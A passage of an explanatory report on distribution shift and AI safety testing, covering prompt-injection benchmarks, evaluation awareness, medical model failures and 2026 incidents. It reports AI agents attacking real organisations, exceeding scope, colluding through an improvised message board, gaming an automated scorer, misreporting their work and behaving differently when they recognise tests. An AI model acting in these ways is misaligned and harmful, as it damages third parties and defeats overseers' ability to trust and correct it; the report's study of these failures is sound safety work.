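D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers build stress tests around the requirements of each application, instead of relying on a standard benchmark, and check whether the results are stable across retrained copies. In their experiments, success on one stress test was often a poor predictor of success on another, so passing one test does not show that a model is generally robust. They also treat each result as a fact about one trained model, not about its architecture or training method, so a developer who retrains a model has to test it again.

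To get a better model, developers can add a criterion that distinguishes between the candidates, such as a limit on how much the model may use a suspect feature. Averaging the candidates' predictions is a popular alternative, but it may not help if some of them generalise badly. The extra criterion need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records relied partly on the time of day and on which laboratory tests doctors had ordered. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without timestamps did just as well on ordinary data.

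### When the tested model becomes an agent

Safety evaluators reason the same way when they state a requirement and then devise situations in which a model might violate it. They can rarely retrain a large language model dozens of times to check that a result is stable, because each run costs too much. They also often test a different system from the one people will use.

Many safety tests are questionnaires. The tester describes a situation in a few sentences and asks a language model to choose between fixed responses. In one question from TrustLLM, a widely cited collection, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such answers are poor evidence of what an agent will do. An agent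 is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's inputs and carries out its commands.

To judge from a model's answers whether it is safe in use, a tester has to assume that the answers predict how the model acts inside a scaffold and that its behaviour generalises across real situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly challenge the first assumption, arguing that an agent differs from a bare model in its inputs, outputs, interactions with its surroundings and internal processing.

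They illustrate the difference in inputs with a model that works at an AI company. In a questionnaire, the model might read an explicit statement that a new version will replace it tomorrow. As an agent, it would have to work this out from an email, which it might read alongside lunch plans, a fire safety policy and gossip about a rival's product. The outputs also differ, since a model answering a questionnaire only picks an option, while an agent with control of a keyboard and mouse could in principle do anything a remote worker can.

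Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare the problem to personality testing. A questionnaire on extraversion is useful only if people with high scores also behave in extraverted ways. For a questionnaire to be useful with a language model, the model would also need to predict its own behaviour in situations it hasn't encountered and report that prediction accurately. They accept that their evidence is preliminary and the question remains open. Their objection doesn't apply to a questionnaire that only measures how well a model predicts people's moral judgements.

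This goes beyond distribution shift as defined at the start, which concerns one model and two distributions of data. The retina classifier stayed the same when the camera changed. Moving from a questionnaire to an agent changes both the data and the system that processes it, so even a questionnaire with perfectly realistic text would leave out the scaffold.

### ClawSafety

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agents instead. Most of its tests used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer and can have access to files, email and financial accounts. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text into material the agent will read during its normal work, hoping the agent will act on it.

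The benchmark has 120 cases, eight for each combination of five professional settings and three attack channels. The settings are software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and computer infrastructure. The hostile text arrives in a "skill file" (a document that the agent treats as its operating procedure), in an email from an apparently trustworthy sender, or on a web page. Each agent did more than 40 turns of ordinary work before the attack, to make the context realistic. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. They ran every case three times, for a total of 2,520 runs, and used the majority result.

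| Model | Agent framework | Skill files | Email | Web pages | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
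| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

These figures allow comparisons between agents and between kinds of harm, but they do not estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use, because Wei and colleagues refined their attacks against leading models. With OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 never passed on login credentials or took a destructive action, but it leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so. GPT-5.1 leaked data in 93% of those cases, and its rates for the other two harms were 60 to 63%. An overall figure of 40% can combine complete resistance to one harm with frequent failure on another, the kind of difference that worst-group accuracy is designed to expose.

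Changing only the framework moved Sonnet 4.6's overall rate from 40.0% to 48.6%. It also changed which channel was most dangerous, from skill files in OpenClaw to email in Nanobot. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and framework. The direction of this result supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, but the evidence is limited. The overall difference is about ten cases in 120, and only one model ran in all three frameworks. Some of the rates for NemoClaw and Nanobot don't match a whole number of cases out of 40, so Wei and colleagues may have counted them differently. The choice of model made a larger difference (35 percentage points).

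### Harmless tests and real consequences

Wei and colleagues ran every agent on an isolated machine and intercepted its outgoing messages, so that a successful attack would harm nobody. Any responsible tester has to take precautions of this kind, and they lead to a general argument about the limits of testing:

1. Before release, developers want evidence that a model will not cause serious harm when it has the opportunity.
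2. The tests themselves must be harmless, so testers remove or simulate the opportunities for harm.
3. In use, a model needs real access to the world to be useful, and that access brings real opportunities for harm.
4. Tests and use therefore differ in whether the model's actions have dangerous consequences, however realistic the test is in other ways.
5. A sufficiently capable model may be able to tell the two apart.
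6. If it can, it may behave differently in each, and its good behaviour in tests says less about its behaviour in use.

The first four steps follow from what tests are for. The last two depend on the model, so evidence can weaken or strengthen them.

A calculation shows how much the sixth step matters. Suppose testers believe there is a 10% chance that a model would cause harm in use, and each test has a 20% chance of exposing a harmful model that cannot recognise tests. After the model passes 20 independent tests, the chance that it is harmful falls to 0.13%. Now suppose a harmful model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Each test then has only a 2% chance of exposing it, and 20 passes reduce the chance that the model is harmful only to 6.9%. The model would have to pass about 220 tests for that chance to fall to 0.13%. If a harmful model recognises every test, the chance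 stays at 10% however many tests the model passes.

No harmless test can distinguish the rule "behave safely" from "behave safely while nothing is at stake", which is a version of the "saferous" rule. In CoinRun, researchers could separate the two goals by moving the coin. The equivalent test here would give an untrusted model a real chance to do serious harm.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Developers must infer how a system will behave on dangerous inputs from its behaviour on safe ones, and a catastrophic error would leave them no chance to correct the method. He expects the problem to get harder as systems improve. For example, a system that is very good at hacking or manipulation would have dangerous options in more situations, so fewer situations would be safe for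 testing.

Carlsmith doesn't consider the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although he has never tested this. Developers also need good behaviour only on the dangerous inputs that a system will actually meet. And they can study an AI system far more thoroughly than anyone can study a person, by trying huge numbers of safe inputs and observing how each change in training affects the results. If the system is not hiding its behaviour, they can also learn from changes between safe settings that are comparable to the change from safe to dangerous inputs. On this argument, testing still has some value, but how much depends largely on whether the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

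### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about research on training models not to scheme, describes a small training run in which evaluation awareness rose even though the researchers had removed examples of it from the training data. The speaker took this as a sign that it will probably appear by default in models trained with reinforcement learning.

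These findings concern awareness that a model puts into words. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.50. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

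Some of this success may come from differences that have little to do with testing. Ordinary chats made up 76% of the test records but only 56% of the records of real use, and the rest involved agents. A model that simply labelled every chat a test would have an AUC of about 0.60. Li and colleagues identify the model that wrote the replies in the records of real use as another confounder. All the models they asked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. In distribution shift terms, the writer's style is a spurious feature in the measurement of evaluation awareness.

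A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one version mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and defined a direction as the average difference in a model's internal activations between the two versions. Positions along this direction separated real conversations from honesty-test questions, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions gave no sign of evaluation awareness.

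The internal signal also hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed some models' activations towards the "evaluator" side, those models mentioned tests more often. This suggests that the signal is somewhat connected to what the models write, although the signal may partly reflect how casual conversations and test questions differ in style. A developer who trained a model to stop mentioning tests might remove only the visible evidence.

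Evaluation awareness has already affected one assessment. Heidari and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model's output described the situation as a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites several findings that suggest a small effect. In one, only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. In another, the awareness models expressed had a limited effect on their behaviour. The sixth step of the argument is therefore uncertain for current models, though a small average effect would not rule out a large effect in rare situations where the harm is severe.

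Evaluation awareness may also make a model behave either better or worse in tests. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has concluded that nothing in the simulation is real. The second kind of model would look more dangerous in tests than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes two ways a model can interpret a test. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its limits. A single score for evaluation awareness would hide this difference.

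### Making tests more like use

One response is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic tried this with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another, by rewriting implausible scenarios and adding a classifier that checks for realism. In tests of ten models, each change reduced the rate of evaluation awareness. But models may recognise artificial features that neither people nor the classifier notice, and a lower measured rate does not establish that they have stopped recognising tests.

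Testers can also start from real usage. They take a recorded conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write a replacement. This removes much of the shift in inputs because the user's messages are real, but the earlier replies still come from an older model. Li and colleagues replaced progressively more of each conversation, up to the last nine messages, and found that the original model's effect persisted. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible, and offer a statistical correction for other cases.

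Records of past use cannot cover everything a new model will do. If it can complete longer tasks than its predecessor, people will give it work that isn't in the records. For an agent, testers also have to simulate the results of any new action, because the records only show the results of the old model's actions. These tests address the shift in inputs much better than they address the change from harmless to dangerous consequences.

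The remaining difference is hard to measure for the same reason. Testers could compare a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in a convincing imitation of real use, but the imitation would be a harmless test too. Some safety researchers propose asking trusted experts with good tools to distinguish tests from real use instead. If the experts cannot, a model of similar ability may not be able to either. This method is expensive and imperfect, and it would provide little evidence about a model much more capable than the experts.

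### A test that stopped a release

A failed test can justify delaying a model, even if a pass would not have proved it safe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI shelved a release planned for October 2026 because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking for further instructions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

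OpenAI already had an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of models such as GPT-6 Astra, the previous model. The later decision is better evidence of the value of such tests, because it overrode a planned public release. But the only public accounts are press reports and remarks by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. They give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how much worse the model was or how close it came to passing.

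GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by becoming less likely to stop before completing a task. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. That trade-off makes pure underspecification a less likely explanation. If the training data had not determined whether the model would stay within its limits, OpenAI might have found an equally persistent model that did. If training instead rewarded finishing a task even when the model should have stopped to ask, a copy trained with another seed would probably have had the same fault. OpenAI has said it will investigate the cause.

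## Records of deployed systems

Tests before release cover only the conditions developers thought to include, and failures in use show which conditions they missed. Records of these failures also show how people discovered them and whether a method from shift research could have detected them sooner.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, offers a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported and the 0.50 expected from guessing.

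Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 181 stays, and only 22 of these involved sepsis. It missed two thirds of the cases, and seven out of eight alerts were false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations elsewhere with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

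The first version was a regression model with fixed coefficients, so it could not adjust to a hospital whose patients or record-keeping differed from those in its training data. But shift in the inputs may not explain the whole gap, because researchers define sepsis in several ways. A different definition can change the correct label for the same patient record, which is a form of concept shift.

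Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained locally, which is the most direct remedy for a shift between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The studies can't show how much local training contributed to what looks like a large improvement, because Epic also changed the type of model and the studies covered different hospitals.

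The second version's performance still varied widely between institutions, and most of its alerts were false. A model with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alerts, because the share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate. If a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it, 47% of its alerts are correct in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, but only 14% are correct in one where 2% do.

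Unlabelled records could have revealed a change in the inputs, but not a loss of accuracy. Hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, however, so a hospital could run the model silently for a few months and compare its scores with the diagnoses before any alert influences treatment. The validation study of the second version recommends local studies and notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without them.

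### X-ray models that recognised the source

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined some of these models with tools that show which parts of an image influence the output. The models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and they failed on images from new hospitals. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these factors included markers of the patient's left or right side, other annotations, and image borders.

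The training data encouraged these shortcuts. Images of infected patients mostly came from different collections than images of uninfected patients, so anything that identified the collection also predicted the diagnosis.

Invariance methods could have made the wrong choice here. Suppose collection A contains only infected patients and collection B only uninfected ones, and a developer treats each collection as an environment. Cloudy patches in the lungs are common in A but sometimes appear in B, where they have other causes. Among images with such patches,

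P(infected | patches, E = A) = 1 and P(infected | patches, E = B) = 0,

so this genuine sign of disease fails the invariance condition. A border that appears only in A passes, because B contains no images with that border to compare. IRM's practical penalty would not help either, since a model that identifies the collection perfectly has almost no loss in either environment. Group DRO has no infected patients from B to give more weight to. The remedy is to collect both kinds of patient from the same hospitals.

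DeGrave and colleagues warn that even testing a model on external data may not expose its reliance on a shortcut, because the shortcut can also work at a new hospital. In this case, inspecting individual models revealed more than measuring their accuracy did.

### Monitoring for drift

A model that works when a hospital installs it may perform worse later. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure as possible causes. It calls these changes "data drift" or "concept drift" interchangeably, although shift research distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the right answer. The FDA also notes that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

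The FDA has mostly produced proposals and research so far. MedTech Dive reports that a draft guidance from January 2025 recommended a plan for monitoring AI devices after they reach the market. The agency's research programme, described in *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, includes projects on detecting OOD inputs, monitoring drift, and evaluating models across several hospitals. Shift research studies the same problems, so its methods and questions are already moving into regulation.

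In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the paper suggests repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that some of this might require new legal powers, and that the FDA has been reluctant to make such a trade in the past. The paper is for discussion only and sets no policy, according to the FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

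Clinician review supplies the labels that automatic drift detectors lack, but small samples give weak evidence. If a device's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a hospital that reviews 100 cases and raises an alarm at ten or more errors has only a 55% chance of detecting the change. It has about a 3% chance of a false alarm if the rate stays at 5%. Reviewing 400 cases, with an alarm at 29 or more errors, raises the chance of detection above 95% and leaves the chance of a false alarm about the same. If the decline affects only a group that makes up 5% of patients, a random sample needs about 8,000 cases to include 400 from that group.

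Hospitals also have to decide who acts on an alarm. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (November 2026) reported that ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use in hospitals. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's head, gave no timetable. He urged hospitals to settle in advance who has the authority to take a device offline, and questioned how much protection a nominal human check provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at each X-ray without knowing how often clinicians catch the model's errors.

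### A pedestrian away from the crossing

In 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The crash shows how a driving system can fail in a situation its designers did not provide for, and how human supervision can fail at the same time. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation report in 2019.

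The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not recognise in time that she was crossing in front of the car. The Board found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator was looking at her phone, and the Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

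This was only partly a failure of learning. The designers had built in an assumption about where pedestrians cross, and more varied training data might not have removed it. A stress test under shifted conditions, such as a dummy crossing a closed track away from a crosswalk, could have exposed the fault cheaply. The changing classifications also signaled uncertainty, and a system that slowed down whenever it could not classify an object in its way would have been safer. Amodei and colleagues recommend this kind of caution.

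### Simulated targets that were real

In 2026, language model agents attacked real organisations during tests that their developers meant to be isolated. The agents were not in public use, but they caused harm outside the tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, which require a model to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

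| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database | Recognised that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the attack might be real, then decided it was in a simulation |
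| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Distribution shift explains much of this. Attacking the target is right in a simulation but wrong on the open internet. If we count only the prompt as the input, the correct action changed while the input stayed the same, as in concept shift. But the models also received evidence that distinguished the two situations, and they often misread it. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was staged, probably because most of its training text was older. It mistook a real environment for a test, which is the reverse of the usual concern about evaluation awareness.

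An OOD detector would probably not have helped much, because these tests often include realistic details on purpose. Checking the network connections before the tests began would have prevented the break-ins without any new method. Nobody noticed the break-ins for months, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic found them only because a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to look.

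The four runs by Opus 4.7 are harder to attribute to a mistaken belief. Anthropic concludes that the model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its more detailed account mentions this assumption for only two of the runs. In the other two, the model apparently recognised that the target was real and attacked it anyway.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular software vulnerability. Agents escaped the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

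Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

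Some of this fits the pattern of a rule that generalises too far. OpenAI's training rewards models for cooperating through a tool it provides. In this training, the rules "cooperate through the approved tool" and "cooperate with other agents wherever you find them" produce the same behaviour. OpenAI believes that unauthorised cooperation began as a generalisation from this training, and describes the message board as outside the models' usual training distribution.

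The situation had some precedent. OpenAI's own review found that agents had sometimes improvised ways to communicate during training, even when the tool was unavailable, and that training had reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

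Shift explains even less about the agents' attempts to cheat. Under their instructions, they had to use the intended vulnerability and would fail if they used another method. Wijk and colleagues report that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. Training had also rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating of this general kind became more common over the training runs behind the incident.

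This cheating is reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralisation, so minimax regret training, which relies on correct rewards, would not remove it. Invariance methods would not remove it either if cheating earned rewards in every training environment. Developers would have to correct the rewards or stop giving agents tasks that they can only pass by cheating.

Such tasks played a large part in the incident. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A stress test that combined an impossible task with a forbidden shortcut could have revealed the tendency before July, and designing it would have required only a few lessons from earlier training runs.

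OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. It detected suspicious activity from the new attack on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A better anomaly detector would have added another alert, but people had already failed to recognise what the earlier alerts meant. Schabacker's question about who can take a device offline also applies here.

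The test set-up also made the agents more dangerous than OpenAI's products, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, using the software and instructions from its coding product could reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the original rate. As in ClawSafety, the software around a model had a large effect. But the models may still have a tendency that the instructions suppress, and the experiments measured only the kind of attack that OpenAI already knew about.

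### How much the records can establish

The medical studies can compare predictions with outcomes for all patients, including those who triggered no alert, but the agent incidents have no comparable record. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks a real system when it can. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, and many of the other runs may not have given Claude a similar opportunity.

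Differences between the models are equally uncertain. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped, which Anthropic calls consistent with better behaviour in more advanced models. But each model faced a different exercise, and two of the models appear in only one run each. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

The companies also have an interest in how outsiders interpret these events. OpenAI's finding that its training rewarded cheating is more credible because it reflects badly on the company. Independent checking is more necessary for OpenAI's finding that its product safeguards would have caught the attack, and for Anthropic's view that its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures.

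The outside investigation could not settle these questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the investigation and limited the period it covered. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence that cheating grew during training comes only from OpenAI. They also could not run the research model, and OpenAI withheld some information about how it was trained.

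More recorded incidents would help only if investigators could study their causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. They could then repeat an incident, changing one condition at a time, such as removing the message board or making the task solvable, to measure how much each condition contributed.

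## Where the two fields talk past each other

OpenAI described the message board in the Hugging Face attack as outside its models' usual training distribution. The outside investigators described agents that knew the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. Both descriptions may be correct, but a shift researcher would probably start from OpenAI's and an alignment researcher from the investigators'.

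Each field also treats the other as one of its own subtopics. In *AI Alignment*, Jiaming Ji and colleagues divide alignment research into four areas: learning from feedback, learning under distribution shift, assurance (which includes safety tests and interpretability) and governance. Under distribution shift, they discuss changes to the training algorithm that might prevent goal misgeneralisation, and adversarial training, which widens the range of training data. Liu and colleagues start from the causes of shift and place inner alignment under trustworthiness, one of their four safety headings.

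Other overviews differ just as much. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers, and finds four clusters. One combines methods such as neural networks and random forests with the ordinary machine learning concerns of generalisation, accuracy, and robustness to noise and outliers. By contrast, Google DeepMind's plan for advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), leaves out the science of generalisation, which it describes as relevant to misalignment but not yet mature enough to be sure of adding value.

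### What counts as out of distribution

For a classifier trained from scratch, "out of distribution" means different from one known set of training data. A language model has at least two such sets, the web text used in pretraining and the much smaller data used in fine-tuning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of InstructGPT. OpenAI used human feedback to train it to follow instructions in English, but it also followed them in French. The pretraining data already included French text, but following instructions in French was new.

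A researcher who wants to know whether a model can handle new inputs has to compare the test data with the pretraining data. Otherwise the model may pass because it has already seen similar examples, as CLIP may have done with paintings. Safety researchers often care more about later training, because the model learns to refuse harmful requests then. Kumar and colleagues, for example, compared their test prompts with the safety training prompts. A harmful request in an unusual format could be common in the pretraining data but absent from the safety training data, so an "out-of-distribution" result is hard to interpret unless researchers specify which training data they used for the comparison.

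The two fields also disagree about whether small shifts matter. Ngo and colleagues argue that even a very small shift could change the behaviour of a deceptively aligned system. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave well unless the calendar date indicated deployment. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived safety training. Ngo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether news articles could have been part of its pretraining data, and it classified all of them correctly. With the dates removed, it could still use clues such as a person's new job. This second experiment did not test whether GPT-4 could tell training from deployment.

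A change of date also shows the limits of measuring the size of a shift. If every prompt in use carries a later date than every prompt in training, a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by reading the date. Measured by how well a classifier can separate them, the shift is as large as possible, yet it is harmless for most models. The measured size of a shift is a poor guide to its danger unless we also know how the model responds to the difference.

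### A more capable model in the same environment

An online exchange raises the question of whether a model can become dangerous without any distribution shift. In *My understanding of the alignment problem*, Daniel Dewey describes two ways training could produce harmful models. In the first, "evaluation breakdown", a model's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its evaluators, so it can earn good evaluations by hiding bad outcomes. In the second, "high-level distribution shift", the basic workings of the domain stay the same, so the model remains competent, but the broader situation changes. For example, a model might commit fraud once it could get away with it, or keep maximising sales after it became clear that the product was harmful.

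A commenter whom Dewey calls Richard objected that a model could grow more intelligent while training in one environment until it realised that it could turn against its developers. He compared this to human evolution. In their ancestral environment, humans developed the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species. They then changed their environment themselves, so the shift resulted from the underlying problem. He added that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the concept of distribution shift doesn't narrow anything down.

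Dewey replied that both cases fit his framework. If a more capable model finds a new harmful behaviour, either its evaluators fail to recognise the harm or training never included the situations where the behaviour appears. An earlier version's good behaviour is no reason to expect the same from a newer one. Richard answered that this would make every catastrophe a shift problem by definition, because the model had caused no catastrophes in training. He accepted that shifts happen before catastrophes but thought they explained little. In his view, the danger comes from how a system thinks, much as the danger humans pose comes from their minds rather than where they live.

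The formal definition of distribution shift partly settles this, because it compares two distributions of data without reference to the model. Suppose a robot works in a building with a locked storeroom, and further training teaches it to pick the lock. The building hasn't changed, but the robot now sees the inside of the storeroom, so the distribution of its inputs has shifted, as Dewey's reply suggests. Now suppose the robot receives the same inputs as before but chooses a different action because it can foresee more consequences. P(X, Y) is then unchanged, and only the model differs. Richard is right that the concept of shift adds nothing here, and a method that compares environments would find no difference. Dewey's practical point still holds, since developers would have to test each new version.

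### Alignment as behaviour or as a goal

The same difference in outlook leads to two definitions of alignment. Plaut prefers to define it by observable behaviour, so that an agent that acts as intended is aligned, at least in that situation. In his example, a designer wants an agent to make as many paperclips as possible within legal and ethical limits, but the agent has learned only to make as many as possible. If the agent has no opportunity to break the rules, it acts exactly as its designer wants.

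Ngo and colleagues define alignment in terms of a system's goals. They say a system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. The goal is aligned to the extent that it matches widespread human preferences. By this definition, the paperclip agent is misaligned from the start, even if it never breaks a rule.

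Plaut's definition is easier to test, and the goal-based definition assumes a coherent goal that the agent may not have. Ngo and colleagues regard the extent to which existing networks plan towards such goals as an open question. But if researchers could identify an agent's goal, they could use it to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. Under Plaut's definition, passing a test shows that the agent is aligned in the tested conditions, whereas under the goal-based definition it is evidence of alignment only if an agent with the wrong goal would probably have failed.

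### Average loss and a single catastrophe

Shift researchers usually report average accuracy or worst-group accuracy, but extremely rare disasters barely change either one. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, and each catastrophe counts as one error. At a million tasks a day, it causes about one catastrophe a day, yet its average accuracy is 99.9999%. If we sort the tasks into 100 equal groups and all the catastrophes fall into one, its worst-group accuracy is still 99.99%, far better than the 91% that Group DRO achieved on Waterbirds.

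Assigning each catastrophe a loss of a billion would make the true average loss very large, but it would not make catastrophes easier to find. To establish with 95% confidence that catastrophes occur in fewer than one in a million tasks, a tester would need to run about three million tasks without one, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones the system handles in use.

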